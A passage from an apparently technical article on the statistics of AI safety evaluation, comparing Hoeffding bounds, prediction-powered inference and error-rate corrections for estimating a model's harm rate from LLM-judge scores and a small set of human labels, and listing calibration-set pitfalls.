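An evaluator who wants a guarantee at every sample size could apply Hoeffding's inequality separately to p, s and f, allowing each a third of the 5% error probability. With only 20 harmful responses in the calibration set, the interval for s would run from 55% to 100%. The least favourable combination of values would then give an upper limit of 25% on the true harm rate, compared with 11.8% from Hoeffding's interval using the labels alone.

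Graded scores make this correction harder because the evaluator has to estimate how often the judge gives each grade to responses of each true grade. On a five-point scale, that means estimating 20 separate rates. Lee and colleagues simulated a six-grade version with 200 labels. The correction removed most of the judge's bias towards the middle grades, but it made the count for one middle grade about five times as variable.

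### Testing whether a model is below a harm limit

When Feng and colleagues translate a harm limit α into a judged rate, α′ = f + (s − f)α, they use estimated error rates. They therefore subtract a safety margin, and the model passes only if the judge's average falls below the result. The margin at 95% confidence is 1.645 times the square root of

α′(1 − α′)/n + α² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − α)² f(1 − f)/m₀.

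For a limit of 10%, the judge in the running example gives α′ = 18%. The margin is 2.6 points, so the model passes if the judge flags less than 15.4% of responses. A model with a true harm rate of 5% would pass about 81% of the time, compared with about 99% if the evaluator tested the 400 human labels directly.

Feng and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations and on three labelled datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe responses. Their test kept the rate of false passes near or below the intended 5%. It approved more safe models than direct human testing when the judge was good, and fewer when the judge was poor. The simulations that used a fixed limit set it at 25%, so they provide less evidence about rare harms.

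The paper's proof does not give finite-sample control of false passes in the sense of Hoeffding's inequality, although the abstract uses the term "finite-sample". The theorem limits the false-pass probability to 5% plus terms that shrink as the inverse square roots of the sample sizes, with unspecified constants. The paper lists its reliance on normal approximations as a limitation, especially with tiny calibration sets or rare failures.

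The gap can be large. Suppose a model's harm rate is exactly 10%, so it should fail, and the judge detects 97% of harmful responses and never flags a harmless one. The calibration set contains 10 harmful and 90 harmless responses. The judge has a 74% chance of detecting all ten harmful ones, which would make the estimated detection rate 100%, and the formula then includes no uncertainty in that estimate. With 10,000 judged items, the model passes about 19% of the time. With 100,000, it passes about 69% of the time, because the margin shrinks while the error in the estimated detection rate remains.

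Exact Clopper–Pearson limits, which Feng and colleagues suggest for such cases, would fix this. With ten detections out of ten, the detection rate could still be as low as 66% at 98.3% confidence, so a judged rate of 6.6% could correspond to a true rate of 10%. A model with a judged rate of 9.7% would then have no realistic chance of passing.

One of the paper's examples shows how unstable small calibration sets are. With 25 labels, the test approved a toxicity classifier whose error rate was 41%, against a limit of 30%. The judge's estimated false-alarm rate was 53% in that sample, but 0%, 8% and 16% in three other samples of 25 for the same classifier and judge. These samples were chosen to show disagreements between methods, so they aren't typical, and a test at the 5% level will sometimes approve a bad model, but 25 labels are still too few to support a safety claim.

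### Adding the average human correction

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating s and f separately. The evaluator takes the judge's mean score on the large set and adds the mean difference between human and judge scores on the calibration set:

estimate = (mean judge score on N items) + (mean of human score − judge score on m items).

In the running example, the judge flags 1,400 of the 10,000 items, or 14%. Of the 400 items in the calibration set, people label 20 harmful and the judge flags 56. The mean difference is (20 − 56)/400, or −9 percentage points, so the estimate is 14% − 9% = 5%. The estimate's expected value equals the true harm rate whatever the judge's bias, as long as both sets come from the same population. The method also works for graded scores without any extra rates.

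GLIDE's *Case Study* tested its accompanying software package for this kind of estimate on R-Judge, a benchmark of conversations between users and AI agents. Human experts marked 52.5% of the conversations unsafe, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 65.5% unsafe. This 13-point bias is more than twice the Hoeffding half-width for a benchmark of R-Judge's size, so an interval around the judge's average misses the human rate. Across 1,000 random draws of 100 labelled conversations, intervals from the combined estimates had the intended coverage. Sampling labels within five application areas, such as finance and programming, made 100 labels as informative as 157.

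### Why Hoeffding's inequality gives the judge no weight

The difference between a human score and a judge score can be −1, 0 or 1. Its range is therefore 2, compared with 1 for a single score. Hoeffding's inequality for terms with different ranges gives the combined estimate a half-width of

t = √( (ln(2/δ)/2) × (1/N + 4/m) ).

For N = 10,000 and m = 400, the half-width is √(1.844 × 0.0101) = 0.136, or 13.6 points. The human labels alone give 6.8 points, so adding 10,000 judge scores doubles the width of the interval. Adding millions more would still leave the half-width at about 13.6 points.

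A smaller weight on the judge doesn't solve the problem. Multiply every judge score by a weight w between 0 and 1, both in the large set and in the calibration set. The estimate stays unbiased. Each weighted difference now lies between −w and 1, a range of 1 + w, so the half-width is

t = √( (ln(2/δ)/2) × (w²/N + (1 + w)²/m) ).

Both terms grow with w, and a negative weight also widens the interval. The half-width is therefore smallest at w = 0, which drops the judge scores from the formula. A weight of one half gives a half-width of 10.2 points.

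The judge is useful because it usually agrees with people, which makes most of the differences zero. A bound that uses only the range of the differences doesn't get tighter when most of them are zero. Even if the evaluator knew that the judge never missed a harmful response, so that every difference was −1 or 0, the half-width would be 6.9 points, no better than with the labels alone.

Methods that use the variance can benefit from the judge's scores. Suppose the differences between judge and human labels have a variance of 0.05, as they would if the two disagreed on 5% of items and the errors cancelled out. At a true harm rate of 30%, a normal interval for the combined estimate has a half-width of 2.4 points, compared with 4.5 from the human labels alone. At a true rate of 5%, the half-width is 2.2 points for the combined estimate and 2.1 for the labels alone. The judge adds nothing there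 because human labels vary little when harm is rare, so there is little variance to remove.

These intervals are approximate. An empirical Bernstein interval would restore the coverage guarantee and still use the variance, but with 400 labels the half-width for the correction alone would be 8.4 points. That is wider than the 6.8 points from a Hoeffding interval that uses only the labels.

### How many labels a judge can save

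The weight that minimises the variance depends on the covariance between human and judge scores. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that no other unbiased estimate can have a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with this weight, if it treats the scores as black boxes. The judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

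1 / (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between human and judge scores on the same item. This limit holds however many items the judge scores.

For the judge in the running example, the best weight is about 0.30. The judge's r² is 0.25 at a true harm rate of 5% and 0.60 at 30%, although its error rates are the same in both cases. The table compares the methods at both harm rates.

| Method, 400 labels and 10,000 judged items | Half-width at 5% harm | Half-width at 30% harm |
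|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone, Hoeffding | 6.8 points | 6.8 points |
| Human and judge combined, Hoeffding | 13.6 points | 13.6 points |
| Human labels alone, normal | 2.1 points | 4.5 points |
| Correction by error rates, normal | 3.8 points | 3.9 points |
| Combined with full weight on the judge, normal | 3.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Combined with the best weight, normal | 1.9 points | 2.9 points |

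(The best weight of 0.30 applies at 5% harm; at 30% harm it is about 0.72.)

The best combination of human labels and judge scores makes 400 labels about as informative as 530 labels alone when the harm rate is 5%, and about as informative as 940 when it is 30%. At 5%, an evaluator might reasonably skip the judge and report the exact Clopper–Pearson interval from the labels. With 20 harmful responses out of 400, that interval runs from 3.1% to 7.6%, and it has guaranteed coverage, which the combined interval lacks.

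Dorner and colleagues also proved that a judge can at most double the effective number of human labels if it agrees with people no more often than the tested model succeeds. On a safety benchmark, success means a safe response. A model with a 5% harm rate is safe 95% of the time, so the limit applies to a judge with 90% agreement. At a 30% harm rate, the limit no longer applies to that judge, and unlimited judge scores could multiply the effective number of labels by about 2.5.

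The limit was meant for new models that outperform their judges at the task itself. This applies less well to safety, where recognising a harmful answer may be much easier than training a model never to give one. If the judge's false-alarm rate fell from 10% to 1%, it would agree with people on 98.6% of items at a 5% harm rate and could make each human label worth 3.7 labels used without the judge. The limit is therefore not a reason to reject very accurate judges. In the paper's experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, label savings above a factor of two were rare and occurred only when strong models judged much weaker ones.

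A judge that often agrees with human labels doesn't necessarily reduce how many of them are needed. At a 5% harm rate, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the human labels 95% of the time, but just as many labels are needed as without it.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for the squared correlation, r², based on extensive simulations. A judge is worth combining with human labels if r² is at least 0.4, where each human label becomes as informative as about 1.5 labels without the judge, and isn't worth using if r² is below about 0.2. By this rule, the judge in the running example is marginal at a 5% harm rate and clearly useful at 30%.

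Arawjo warns mainly about comparisons that use raw judge scores. The simulations measured how often a standard test found a nonexistent difference when the judges' biases differed between conditions. On rating scales, false positives peaked when a common measure of agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no scores, better agreement reduced false positives, but the rate was still about 37% at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). With prediction-powered corrections, the rate stayed near the intended 5%.

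A likely reason is that an accurate judge makes few random errors that could mask a small bias. Suppose two models each have a true harm rate of 5%, and a judge detects 99% of harmful responses from each. It wrongly flags 1% of the first model's harmless responses and 2% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes longer refusals. The judge agrees with people on at least 98% of items for both models. With 10,000 items per model, a standard test would still indicate, about 79% of the time, that the second model is less safe.

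### Allowing for a limited bias

An evaluator with no labels can assume that the judge bias is at most B in either direction. The distance from the judge's mean to the true harm rate is no more than the sampling error plus B, so the interval

X̄ ± (t + B)

contains the true rate with at least 95% probability, where t is Hoeffding's half-width. For 400 items and B = 9 points, the half-width is 15.8 points, and an observed rate of 14% gives an interval from 0% to 29.8%. With 10,000 items it is still 10.4 points, because more items reduce only t. If template families make the scores dependent, a bound for dependent scores can replace t.

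This repair keeps Hoeffding's guarantee without human labels, but only if the judge bias is no larger than B. Measured judge biases range from almost zero to more than 40 points, so an evaluator can't assume a B of 2 or 3 points without evidence. An evaluator who estimates B from labels again needs a calibration set, and has to include the chance that the estimate is too low in the 5% error probability.

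The allowance is more useful in reverse, for finding how much the judge would have to understate harm to change the conclusion. Suppose the judge flags 2% of 2,000 responses, and the developer's limit is 10%. The one-sided Hoeffding bound on the judged rate is 4.7%, so the model is below the limit unless the judge understates harm by at least 5.3 points. At a true rate of 10%, the judge would have to miss more than half of the harmful responses to do that. Readers can use evidence about similar judges to assess how plausible that is.

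Limits on the judge's error rates can be more informative than a single limit on its bias. Suppose the evaluator knows that the judge flags between 80% and 100% of harmful items (s) and between 8% and 12% of harmless ones (f). An observed rate of 14% on 400 items then implies a true rate of at most 17.8%. If f could be anywhere from 0% to 12%, the upper limit would be 26%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to set limits of this kind. The limits for each error rate are a 75% credible interval, a Bayesian range that contains the rate with 75% probability. The method then finds the harm rate, and the error rates within those limits, that best explain all the data. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% with separate rates for different levels of judge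 confidence. The gains were largest with few labels.

But a lower squared error doesn't imply better coverage. The method allows some bias to reduce variance, and two independent 75% intervals would both contain the truth only about 56% of the time. An evaluator therefore can't base a 95% interval on these limits.

Despite its name, bias-bounded evaluation does not supply a value for B. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) measure how much a judge's scores change when they alter something irrelevant, such as formatting. They then compress the scores towards a central value and add random noise. This guarantees that another random change of the same kind will rarely move the scores by more than a chosen amount. On a benchmark of general chatbot questions, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the originals.

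This guarantee limits how sensitive the judge is to the changes tested, but not how far its scores are from human labels. Feuer and colleagues state that the "ideal judgment" in their definitions need not be correct. A judge that overstates harm by 9 points under every format would pass without any adjustment. Compressing the scores could move their average further from the human average.

### What a calibration set cannot repair

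People often label the responses that are easiest to obtain, so whether the correction works depends on what those responses share with the benchmark. Suppose half the calibration set is harmful, as in many sets built for testing judges. The judge in the running example flags 50% of it, the same share as the human labelers. The mean difference between human and judge labels is then zero, so prediction-powered inference leaves the benchmark's 14% unchanged, although the true rate is 5%. Lee and colleagues showed the same problem in simulations. Their correction still gives the right answer here because it only requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets.

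The judge's detection and false-alarm rates can change when the attacks or the tested model change. Suppose the judge detects 90% of harmful answers to plain requests and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If it detects only 50% of harmful answers when a jailbreak makes the model answer in fiction, a true harm rate of 5% becomes a judged rate of 12%, and correcting with the old rates gives 2.5%. If detection instead stays at 90% and the false-alarm rate falls to 5%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero, so the model appears to give no harmful answers. The interval does not account for either change. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate rates for groups such as short and long responses, but this requires enough labels in every group.

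The safest approach is to draw the labelled items at random from the benchmark after the tested model has answered. Arawjo treats this as a requirement. Random sampling removes the need to assume anything about how the judge behaves elsewhere. It also handles dependence if the evaluator only wants the harm rate among the responses already collected, because Hoeffding's 1963 paper proved that the inequality holds for random draws without replacement from a fixed list. So if people label 400 responses drawn at random from a list of 10,000, the 6.8-point interval is valid for the human harm rate of that list, even if every prompt came from the same template.

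Labelling only the flagged responses isn't enough to estimate the true harm rate, because it reveals false alarms but not missed harm. In the running example, people who reviewed all 1,400 flagged responses would find 450 harmful ones, but another 50 would remain among the 8,600 that nobody checked. If the judge missed half of the harm, 250 would remain. An evaluator can label a larger share of the flagged responses, but has to sample some of the others too and weight the results to account for the different sampling rates.

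A claim about new prompts needs a calibration set with many templates as well as many items. Suppose the differences between human and judge scores have a variance of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.1 between items from the same template. If 400 labels are spread evenly over ten templates, they carry as much information about the judge's bias as 82 independent labels, and the correction's half-width is 4.9 points instead of the 2.2 points that 400 independent labels would give. Spreading the same number of labels over 40 templates reduces it to 3.0 points. An evaluator who ignores the correlation would report 2.2 points in both cases. If the judge is always wrong on a template that is missing from the calibration set, the calibration data can't reveal it.

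The labels must also not be used to choose the judge. If an evaluator tries 12 judge prompts and keeps the one that best matches the 400 labels, that match is partly luck, so the correction will tend to understate the judge's errors on the remaining items. Feng and colleagues and Arawjo both advise tuning the judge on separate data. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 labels per condition, but that is far too few for rare harms. At a harm rate of 5%, a random set of 30 has a 21% chance of containing no harmful responses. If the judge disagrees with people on 1% of items, a set of that size has a 74% chance of containing no disagreements, in which case the correction and its estimated uncertainty are both zero.

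Finally, errors in the human labels carry over into the corrected interval. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a fixed rule for settling disputes. If hurried annotators wrongly mark 2% of harmless responses as harmful, a model with a true harm rate of 0.5% will appear to have a rate of about 2.5%, and more labels of the same kind will only narrow the interval around that figure.
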